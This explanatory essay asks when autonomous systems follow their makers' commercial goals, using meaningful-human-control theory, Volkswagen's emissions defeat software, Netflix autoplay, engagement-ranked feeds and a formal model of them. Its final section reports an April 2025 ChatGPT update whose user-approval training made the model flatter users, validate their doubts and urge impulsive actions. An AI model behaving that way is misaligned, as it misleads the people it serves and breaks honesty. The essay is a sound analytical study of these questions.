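# Commercial Goals of Designers and Manufacturers as Reasons That Autonomous Systems Follow

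## What it means for a machine to be under human control

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that keeps people responsible for what the system does. An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out tasks with little direct human intervention, such as a self-driving car, a drone or software that chooses what a person watches next. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, credit it to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that from 2013 argued for such control over every individual attack. Supporters held that a soldier who simply presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts does not meaningfully control the weapon. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since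 applied the idea to cars, medical robots and recommender systems, although its precise meaning remains open. One unsettled question concerns makers, the firms that design, build or sell these systems, because their products may respond to the firms' business aims when users or the wider society would prefer something else.

Autoplay on the video service Netflix is a small example. When an episode ends, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer does something. Autoplay is on by default, and since 2020 viewers have been able to turn it off, but only through the account settings in the browser version.

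Viewers have mixed feelings about autoplay. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes a trial with 76 regular users in the United States. Half of them switched autoplay off and half kept it on for 10 to 17 days, and the researchers compared their viewing records with those of the previous six months. Both groups watched more than before, probably because they knew they were in a study, but the increase was 21 minutes a day smaller without autoplay. That is a large difference, since participants usually averaged about 50 minutes a day. Sessions without autoplay were also about 17 minutes shorter. Before the trial, 62% of participants were reluctant about content that continues by itself, although all of them had the feature on. Yet 95% felt in control of how long they watched, and participants were split on whether the effects of autoplay outweigh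 its convenience. The researchers excluded anyone who had turned autoplay off in the past, so the sample probably leaves out the people who liked it least.

Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) names revenue and operating margin as the company's primary financial metrics. Netflix has used "engagement" (measured use of a product, such as hours watched) as shorthand for the value that members receive, though it now adds that "not all hours are equal". In its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter*, it called engagement "one proxy to measure the health of the business". It also expects advertising revenue to roughly double in 2026, to about $3 billion, and longer viewing leaves more room for advertisements. The company therefore has an interest in long sessions that a viewer who meant to go to bed does not share. This does not prove that Netflix keeps autoplay on for commercial reasons, since a streaming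 firm can also defend the feature as a convenience.

Lawmakers have a third set of concerns. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection regulation. It is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Companies would have to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, according to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the draft. The Commission's impact assessment estimates the benefit at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of the time that consumers lose to unfair practices. By this method, some of the hours that a manufacturer records as engagement count as a loss to the public.

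### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Whether autoplay is under human control depends, then, on which humans one means. A leading theory of meaningful human control helps make that question precise. It starts from the older problem of how people can be responsible for their actions if those actions have causes.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which has two parts. The mechanism that leads to a person's decision must be "moderately reason-responsive", meaning that it would recognise strong reasons to act differently, and act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who knows he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but whose phobia keeps him indoors, lacks such a mechanism. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which requires her to see that her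 decisions affect the world and that others may react to her because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that method and cannot blame the coin, whereas a victim of brainwashing or subliminal persuasion has not taken responsibility for the mechanism behind the decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extended this account from a single mind to people who act through machines. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone is part of the mechanism that produces the action, so we can ask about the whole arrangement what Fischer and Ravizza asked about the person. The account suited their purpose because it does not base responsibility on a special human power outside ordinary causes. Delegating a decision to a machine therefore need not remove responsibility for it.

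Reason-responsiveness became the *tracking* condition. A system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the person and the effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explained responding with a test borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Good results in the cases that happen to come up are therefore not enough. They give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

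Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and does not respond to humidity. They apply the same reasoning to human motives, using the example of someone who changes jobs whenever another employer offers better pay, and for no other reason. That person is tracking money, and not necessarily anything rewarding in the work itself.

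Autoplay gives a mixed result on this test. The five-second countdown runs the same way whether a viewer wants another episode or has dozed off, and several participants in the Netflix trial did use the service to fall asleep. But the feature does track a viewer's decision to change the setting. Whether it also tracks Netflix's reasons depends on whether the default would change if longer sessions stopped being good for business.

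Fischer and Ravizza's second requirement, ownership, became the *tracing* condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody meets both requirements. Programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. If the weapon then kills the wrong people, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The condition looks easier to meet for autoplay. It would be enough for one Netflix manager to know what the feature does to viewing time and accept that viewers might blame the company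 for it.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of tracking explicitly leaves open whose reasons a system has to track, as long as the agents are human. A system can sometimes fail to track its operator's reasons and still be under meaningful human control, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else along the chain. They list designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as candidates. Control does not guarantee good conduct, since a system under control may pursue bad goals.

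Applying the definition requires a moral choice, because deciding whose reasons are "relevant" means deciding which norms and values a system ought to follow. Two people can therefore accept the tracking condition, agree on every fact about autoplay and still disagree about whether autoplay is under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make such a choice when they suggest that an automated car should always obey the public authority's traffic rules and sometimes respect unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's idiosyncratic reading of them.

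The 2018 definition refers to *moral* reasons, and a maker's wish for higher revenue is not obviously one. Whether it qualifies depends partly on whether "reason" means a consideration that moves someone to act or one that really counts in favour of acting.

Later work has not settled who the relevant humans are. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask how to define the relevant human in a given circumstance. They propose that designers specify in advance the situations in which a system may operate, morally as well as technically, in line with the reasons of the relevant stakeholders. This is useful advice for engineers, but it presupposes a list of stakeholders. Abbink and colleagues find two ideals in the concept, a moral one that individuals keep control and responsibility within a complex technical system, and a political one that society keeps some control over how technology develops.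 A system that serves one ideal will not necessarily serve the other, and the two may call for different lists of stakeholders.

### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sought to give designers a more precise notion of relevance because they worried that a vague one would allow arbitrary design choices. They also treated tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can satisfy to different degrees, whereas the earlier paper had treated them as necessary conditions.

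Their main tool is the *proximity scale*, which orders human reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosophy of action, where a single movement can have many correct explanations, one nested inside another. A car steers right because the driver intends to leave the highway. She intends to leave because she is going home, and she is going home because she wants an early night before work. The intention to steer is a proximal reason, and the wish for an early night is a more distal one. Laws and social norms, which coordinate and constrain individuals' plans, are more distal still.

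Whether a reason is proximal or distal depends on its timing and complexity. Proximal reasons are closer in time to the behaviour than distal ones. Only the relative order matters, so a person on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a proximal reason even though the vehicle responds some 14 minutes later. Distal reasons are also more complex. A distal reason such as driving home breaks down into simpler ones about roads, turns and speeds, and affects the car only through them, while a proximal reason such as braking usually does not break down further. People often have a distal reason without any matching proximal ones. For example, a train passenger plans to arrive at a certain time but has no intentions about the train's speed.

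The scale also connects reasons with the agents who typically hold them. Drivers and other users tend to hold the more proximal reasons, while governments hold distal ones and express them through laws and regulations. Several agents can control the same system at once. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio briefly add that a controller can be a company, a society or a state as well as an individual. They do not say what a company's reasons typically are or where they belong on the scale, and only later versions of the scale include designers.

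An ordering does not yet tell a system what to do when reasons conflict. For that, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a procedure with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it conflicts with no more distal reason.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

They illustrate it with a fictional driver, John, who is going home on autopilot after working very late when he comes to an accident. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he does not feel like it. As the car slows down, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disables both, pulls over with its hazard lights on, places an emergency call, and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go home both conflict with the legal duty to rescue, which is more distal than either. Rule 1 therefore blocks them, and the car acts on the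 duty.

The overriding reason can also be the driver's own. In a companion story, Lucy is steering by hand through thick fog when her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. Her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car follows the plan. A video service that worked the same way would stop after one episode for a viewer who had planned to be asleep by eleven, even if the viewer then wanted to watch another.

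Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that a system can recognise reasons and notice when they conflict without containing a very intelligent machine. The system they have in mind includes people, infrastructure and institutions as well as the device, and designers can build a response to a reason into the technology beforehand. For example, whoever made Netflix play the next episode by default made that choice in advance for every viewer who never opens the settings.

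The two rules are one possible policy, which favours safety and social regulation over individual freedom. A different algorithm could leave more control with users by giving priority to some proximal reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio regard the choice of which reasons to track as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree, and they do not argue that cars should treat drivers as John's car treats him. The rules matter a good deal for makers because nothing can block the most distal reason, since rule 1 gives way only to more distal ones. When no law intervenes, Netflix starts the next episode if its interest in revenue counts as more distal than the viewer's plan to sleep, and does not if that interest counts as less distal. A revenue target is remote in time and very general, so on both of the scale's measures it is nearer to a law than to a viewer's bedtime, but that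 is no reason to think it has a law's authority.

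## What counts as a commercial goal, and how to tell that a system follows it

A revenue target is plainly a commercial goal. Most aims that shape a product are harder to classify, because designers act on reasons from several sources and one cannot tell from the finished product which reasons mattered. The phrase "designers' reasons" can mean at least three things.

Some of the reasons that designers build into a system come from other people. A legislature sets a speed limit, or customers ask for a quieter engine, and engineers turn the demand into a specification. Designers also make technical judgements about what will work, such as how far ahead a camera can see in the rain. And they serve commercial goals, aims a maker has because they benefit the business, such as revenue, market share or lower liability.

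The same line of code can have legal, technical and commercial reasons behind it. For example, an automated-driving feature might never go faster than 130 km/h. That may be the legal limit on motorways. It may also be the highest speed at which the car can stop within the distance its sensors cover. Or the maker may sell a faster version as an upgrade, and the cap gives customers a reason to buy it. All three explanations can be true at once, and we can tell them apart only when something changes. If parliament lowers the limit to 110 km/h and the maker lowers the cap to match, the cap depended on the law. If the maker raises the cap because the sensors have improved, it depended on a technical limit. If the maker raises the cap because the upgrade sells badly, it depended on a commercial goal.

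Whether a goal is commercial depends on why a company holds it, not just on what the goal is. A carmaker may want fewer crashes because crashes kill people, because they lead to lawsuits, or for both reasons. Technical and commercial reasons are also hard to separate, since whether a product "works" depends partly on whether anyone will buy it.

Volkswagen's diesel engines are a real example. In 2006 the company was developing a diesel car for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful pollutants, were about to take full effect. In its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough customers. They chose software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. The engineering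 difficulty arose partly from the number of cars the company hoped to sell. The larger 3.0-litre engines reduced NOx by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea and water, into the exhaust. Using enough of it on the road would have required a bigger tank, leaving less luggage space and making the cars harder to sell.

US law on car emissions separates technical reasons from commercial ones. A carmaker must disclose and justify every design element that senses driving conditions and adjusts the emission controls in response. Weakening the controls in normal driving can be acceptable if, for instance, it protects the vehicle against damage or accident, but not if the reason is to save luggage space.

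### Whose aim it is

An engineer who writes the speed cap may not care how well the upgrade sells. Saying that the firm cares assumes that a firm can have aims. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in 2011 that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent is anything that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on those representations to reach its goals. Even a simple robot that finds fallen cylinders and sets them upright would qualify. So would a company whose procedures for gathering information, making decisions and carrying them out work together in this way.

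*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) discusses a case that makes it hard to equate a company's aims with whatever most of its members want. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial, which the law requires if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
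| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but a court that followed the majority on every question would order a retrial after rejecting both grounds for one. To be consistent, the court has to adopt some view that most of its members reject. A company that needs a coherent plan faces the same problem, so its goals need not match those of most people who work there. Critics of group agency reply that the members' own intentions still explain whatever the group does.

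Volkswagen's case supports List and Pettit up to a point. The company admitted that selling diesels in the United States was one of its important strategic goals. Between 2006 and 2015 the department that developed the engines had four heads, and the software remained through every change. Some of the engineers did not share the aim it served. In the autumn of 2006 several objected to the software, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of the department. In November he decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

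The choice to cheat is harder to attribute to the company as a whole. The supervisors in the plea agreement all ranked below Volkswagen's top management board, and the agreed facts do not show that the board chose this way of reaching the goal. "This wasn't simply the action of some faceless, multinational corporation," said Sally Yates, then US deputy attorney general, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), which also announced charges against six managers and employees. Charging both the company and its staff makes sense if, as *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues, organised groups can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members. The employees' aims were mixed. Volkswagen admitted that they had acted at least partly for its benefit, and that those who later destroyed documents had done so to protect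 both the company and themselves.

### Motivating and normative reasons

An aim that clearly belongs to the firm may still not be the sort of reason that a system under human control has to track. The original definition of tracking refers to moral reasons, while later work often refers to intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that this conflates two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts, while a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of acting, whether or not it motivates anyone. Veluwenkamp adopts accounts on which motivating reasons are mental states, typically a belief and a desire, and normative reasons are facts.

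In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can be mistaken about the facts, as Alida is in this case, or about what the facts count in favour of.

Both motivating and normative reasons occur at every point on the scale from proximal to distal. For example, the driver who steers right to leave the highway, and ultimately to get an early night, can be mistaken about either reason.

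Veluwenkamp's argument that tracking must concern normative reasons runs as follows:

1. The tracking condition gets part of its plausibility from theories on which people are responsible for their actions because they can respond to reasons.
2. According to those theories, people who act under hypnosis or from an irresistible addiction lack control.
3. Such people do respond to motivating reasons. An addict wants a high and believes that the drug will provide one.
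4. What they fail to respond to must therefore be normative reasons, such as the fact that stopping would give the addict a better life.
5. The tracking condition should therefore concern normative reasons as well.

The conclusion matters for designers. One earlier proposal was that a smart heating system's behavior should vary with its user's moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp would have it vary with the user's reasons instead, because people sometimes reason badly.

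Reason internalists would resist the argument because they think normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations. But many internalists mean the motivations a person would have under ideal conditions, so a system that tracked actual motivations would still track the wrong thing. Others accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to be good, which many people find hard to believe. One could also reject the first premise and define control in terms of motivating reasons from the start. Veluwenkamp allows this, but points out that the definition would then need support other than theories of individual responsibility.

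The argument is convincing about what control requires of a person, but it does not show that a system can ignore what people actually want. A car that always did what there was most reason to do, regardless of what its passengers, maker or parliament wanted, would track normative reasons perfectly, but it would be odd to say that any of the three controlled it. Motivating reasons may therefore still be needed to connect a system with a particular controller, which bears on Veluwenkamp's second argument, about who is responsible.

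A firm's wish for profit is a motivating reason because it explains much of what the firm does. It corresponds to a normative reason only if something justifies it. For example, profit may pay wages, keep a useful product on the market or let the firm fulfil a promise to investors. Even then, not every way of earning money is justified, and stronger reasons may count against a particular method.

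A firm can also misjudge its own interest, much as Alida misjudged the weather. By January 2017, Volkswagen's penalties and settlements in the United States had reached about $20 billion, according to U.S. Department of Justice figures. Calling this a misjudgment relies partly on hindsight, since the managers had hoped to escape detection. But by April 2014 staff were telling a supervisor that the fines per vehicle could be substantial, and the concealment continued for more than a year after that.

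Whether a system follows a commercial goal is a factual question about its motivating reasons, so one can investigate it without deciding whether the system ought to follow that goal.

### How an aim gets into a product

A commercial goal can affect a system's behaviour without appearing anywhere in its code. It does so by several routes:

- A learning system has a training objective, the quantity that its training rewards. If the maker chooses a quantity that stands in for revenue, the system may learn behaviour that raises revenue and that no engineer thought of.
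- A default setting applies to everyone who never changes it, as with Netflix's autoplay.
- An interface can make one choice easier than another, for instance by putting the switch for a feature where few people look.
- The maker decides under what conditions the system may operate. A carmaker can allow automated driving on more roads to attract buyers, or on fewer to avoid lawsuits.
- Updates let the maker change a product's behaviour after the sale, and owners have to rely on the maker's account of what has changed.

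Some of these routes are easier to observe than others. Anyone can see a default, and a researcher can compare what people do with and without it, but companies usually keep their training objectives private.

### Varying the business interest

One feature can have several explanations, so its behaviour on a given day does not identify the reason behind it. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the reasons were different. One test is to suppose that the maker's business interest were different, while what users want, what the law requires and what is technically possible stayed the same. If the system's behaviour would change, it follows a commercial goal, at least in part.

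To test the imaginary speed cap, we suppose that the upgrade earned the maker nothing, while the speed limit, the sensors and the drivers' wishes stayed the same. If the maker would then raise the cap, the cap was there to make money. The software need not contain any figure for revenue, because people at the firm would make the change by writing different code or sending out an update. The test therefore applies to the product together with the organisation behind it, which fits the idea that control can run through a long chain of people and devices.

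The variation has to be fairly specific. It should change what a particular feature earns, or how much the firm wants to earn from it. A firm with no interest in sales would not make the product, so a comparison with that firm would lead to the trivial conclusion that everything about the product follows a commercial goal.

The test can also miss a commercial goal when another reason would have been enough to produce the same behavior. Suppose the law requires the 130 km/h cap, and the maker would want it anyway for the sake of the upgrade. Taking away the upgrade leaves the cap in place because the law still requires it. To find the commercial goal, we would also have to vary the law and check whether the cap would remain if the speed limit were repealed.

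### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's software shows how the test works when good evidence is available. Regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place. The emissions test followed a published pattern of speeds, so engineers could program the car to recognise it. According to the official notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the car switched to a mode that met the NOx limits. Otherwise it used a mode with much weaker emissions controls.

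According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had such software, which the law calls a "defeat device". Those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times as much.

The public's reason for the limits, protecting people's health, applied on every road. The cars responded to signs of the test, much as the image classifier that separated wolves from huskies responded to snow, but on the dynamometer they behaved exactly as if they were responding to the public's reason. Volkswagen's engineers built the test detection on purpose. In May 2006, one of them warned colleagues against using the software in its existing form because it was pure "cycle-beating", a way of defeating the official test.

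To apply the test, suppose that Volkswagen had been content to sell fewer diesels in the United States, with the NOx limits, the buyers' wishes and the available technology unchanged. It could then have offered a compliant car to the fewer people who wanted one, or no diesel at all, and would not have needed the software. The company's admissions support this. Supervisors knew that the cars could pass the emissions test only with the software, and that the company could not sell them without official certificates. The link to sales is more direct for the 3.0-litre cars, because the software saved AdBlue and so protected the luggage space and long service intervals that the company thought important for sales. These admissions come from a negotiated agreement, but Volkswagen had a strong incentive to keep them narrow, which makes them more credible.

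Buyers wanted luggage space and few visits to the garage, but that does not show that the software was following their wishes. Volkswagen sold them the cars as "clean diesel", so they did not know that there was a choice to make between convenience and clean air.

A later change to the software is a less clear case. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some 2.0-litre cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test, and they made detection more reliable by checking whether the steering wheel turned. A supervisor approved the steering check in April 2013, and Volkswagen later added it to existing cars during maintenance. It told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

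The legal limits had not changed in the meantime, and owners had always wanted cars that did not break down. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) suggests that Volkswagen may have wanted to reduce its warranty costs, though this is a guess based on the charges. There was also a technical reason for the change, and owners benefited from fewer breakdowns, so we cannot separate the business interest from the other reasons for the update. Still, it is revealing that Volkswagen reduced the stress on the exhaust system by having the emission controls do less on the road, which exposed the public to more pollution.

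### When the internal evidence is missing

Regulators had much less evidence before Volkswagen confessed. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published a study that compared emissions on the road with those on the dynamometer. Two of the three vehicles they had measured on the road, both Volkswagens with 2.0-litre engines, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted NOx. This was also a test by variation, but it varied the driving conditions while Volkswagen's business interest stayed the same. It could show that the cars did not reliably respond to the public's reason, but not whose reason they were responding to or whether they were simply faulty.

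Volkswagen used that uncertainty for over a year, with its employees blaming driving patterns and technical problems while regulators asked more and more specific questions. In March 2015, staff of its subsidiary Audi told the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the same problem, and the board approved the new models the next day. Regulators learned the explanation for the 2.0-litre cars that August only because an employee ignored instructions and told them about the two modes. The board published *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (2015) in September.

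Even then the 3.0-litre engines remained in dispute. Volkswagen denied on 2 November 2015 that they contained any forbidden software. Audi admitted 17 days later that it had failed to disclose at least three devices that adjusted the emission controls, but conceded only that one of them was a defeat device. The company did not concede until July 2016 that parts of two of them met the definition. Knowing that a device exists is evidently not enough to establish whether it has a technical justification.

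Outsiders can change a setting, drive a different route or open a new account and measure what the system does, but they cannot change what a firm stands to earn. Sometimes that changes anyway, for instance when a company starts to sell advertising, and a feature changes soon afterwards. But other things usually change at the same time, so the advertising may not be the cause. If the feature stays the same, the firm may have been slow to react or may have had a second reason to keep it.

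The firm holds most of the evidence that would settle whether a system follows a commercial goal. At Volkswagen and Audi, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, and investigators were lucky that the company later recovered many of them. With a learning system, there may never have been a memo about the behaviour, because nobody decided on it. The best evidence would then be the training objective and the discussions in which the firm chose it. Only Netflix can know whether it would keep autoplay on by default if long sessions stopped being profitable.

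## Engagement: when the maker's goal departs from what users want

Like Netflix, makers of social media feeds and chatbots record what people do with a product, including how long they stay, and keep the versions that people use more. Engagement is a rough measure of what users value and, for a firm that sells advertising or subscriptions, of future income. We can tell which of the two a product follows only when people start to use it more but value it less.

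### How makers optimise for engagement

A social media platform has far more posts to offer than anyone could read, so its software has to rank them. The process usually goes roughly like this:

1. The software gathers candidate posts, for instance from accounts that the user follows.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how the user will react to each post. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.
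3. The software combines these predictions into a single score and puts the posts with the highest scores first.
4. It records what the user does next, and the maker uses the records to train later versions of the model.
5. Engineers compare versions in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. They keep the one that does best on the company's metrics, such as how many people come back.

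If angry posts get more replies and replies raise the score, the feed will show more angry posts, even if nobody decides that it should.

User behaviour shapes chatbots in a similar way, even though they compose their answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updates ChatGPT. The company trains a base model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others whether users like the answer. OpenAI then runs A/B tests to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. Approval differs slightly from engagement, since someone can like an answer and then close the app.

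Makers can also design for engagement directly. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study on the use of chatbots for mental health support, one participant said, "Every chat ends with a series of questions," and compared this to social media. The study distinguishes such design choices from sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which may simply emerge from training.

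### The case for trusting behaviour

Engagement data are plentiful and easy to collect. Every visit produces clicks and viewing times, while few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. Using engagement can also be defended on the principle that people show what they want by what they do, which economists call revealed preference.

Survey answers commit people to nothing, and people like to give answers that flatter them. Someone may tell a survey that she wants documentaries and then spend the evening watching a cooking contest. Her choice seems better evidence of what she wants than her answer, because she gave up an evening for it. Nobody forced her to stay, and she could have switched to a rival service with a few taps. A company that ignored her behaviour in favour of its own idea of what is good for her would be paternalistic. Twitter let users switch to a chronological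 timeline, and its own randomised experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based one.

If the defence is right, a maker's interest in engagement does not threaten users. The product would track users' reasons because the maker profits when it does, much as a baker who wants to sell bread has to bake bread that people like.

However, a choice can reveal one of a person's reasons and conceal another. A viewer who taps on the next video is acting on a very proximal reason, while their plan to be asleep by eleven is more distal on the proximity scale. Engagement data include the tap, but they reflect the plan only if the viewer acts on it.

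### A model of users with inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem formally in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or he may have been hoping that someone would take them away.

The user in the model has two selves. An impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it, while a reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user actually wants. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

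- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without thinking about leaving. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

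A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gets something out of the content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

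average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8. The first phase then lasts five items on average and is worth 5 to the user. Now let the platform make its content more moreish without making it any better:

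| Probability that an item hooks the user (*p*) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, session length rises by 80% and the value to the user falls by 80%. A platform that maximised session length would choose *p* = 5/6, where the user gains nothing from visiting. If it went any further, the user would quit. This may explain why people who delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

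Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If *p* stays at 0 but the content remains interesting for longer, with *q* at 8/9, an average session again has nine items, and its net value is 9. A company that looks only at session length cannot tell this user from the one in the third row, who gains 1. Both sessions would count as equally satisfying under revealed preference.

Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping content is often better. If every increase in *p* raises *v* by the same amount, then at *p* = 0.5 the session lasts six items and its value is 6.5, up from 5. At *p* = 0.8 it lasts nine items but its value falls back to 5, so the platform and the user want the same thing only up to a point.

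A defender of revealed preference can ask why the reflective self's preferences should count as what the whole person wants. Someone who plans to read philosophy but watches comedy instead may have made an unrealistic plan and still enjoyed the evening. The model does not resolve this objection because it assumes that the reflective self is right. It also assumes that users correctly estimate what an average visit is worth to them, which seems optimistic. Still, the defence works only if behaviour is a reliable guide to what people want, and many people who regret an evening online would say that it is not.

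The platform in this model has no profit motive. It aims to make its users happy but fails because it can measure how long they stay, not how much they benefit. A gap between engagement and what users want is therefore not evidence of a commercial goal on its own. If the company's business interest changed but its metric did not, the feed would stay the same. A commercial goal may matter earlier, when the company chooses the metric, because a firm that earns money from long sessions has less reason to look for a better one.

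### Twitter's ranking against what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement diverges from users' stated wishes by recruiting 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated both sets in mixed order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

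Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But for political tweets, they valued the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and left readers with a lower opinion of the other side.

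These differences are modest, and the overall result gives defenders of engagement some support. Participants felt happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and rating 20 tweets one by one is not much like scrolling.

The researchers also built a timeline from the ten tweets each participant rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the participant's political opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed at about the same level. Giving users what they say they want may therefore conflict with what society wants from a feed, even if the maker's interests don't interfere.

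The audit compares two timelines under the same business interest, so it is evidence that training on behaviour has side effects. It does not show why Twitter ranked tweets as it did, since a well-meaning platform using the same metric could have produced the same effects.

### An over-agreeable update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

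According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users seemed to like it.

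This is the clearest case of a side effect of training on user approval. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and in its own account the company mentions no plan to keep people chatting for longer, though it would be unlikely to dwell on one. Its quick withdrawal of the update is evidence against such a plan, unless it was mainly worried about its reputation. A commercial goal may still have had some influence, since the update did well on tests that included usage patterns, and a company that needs users has a reason to value their approval.

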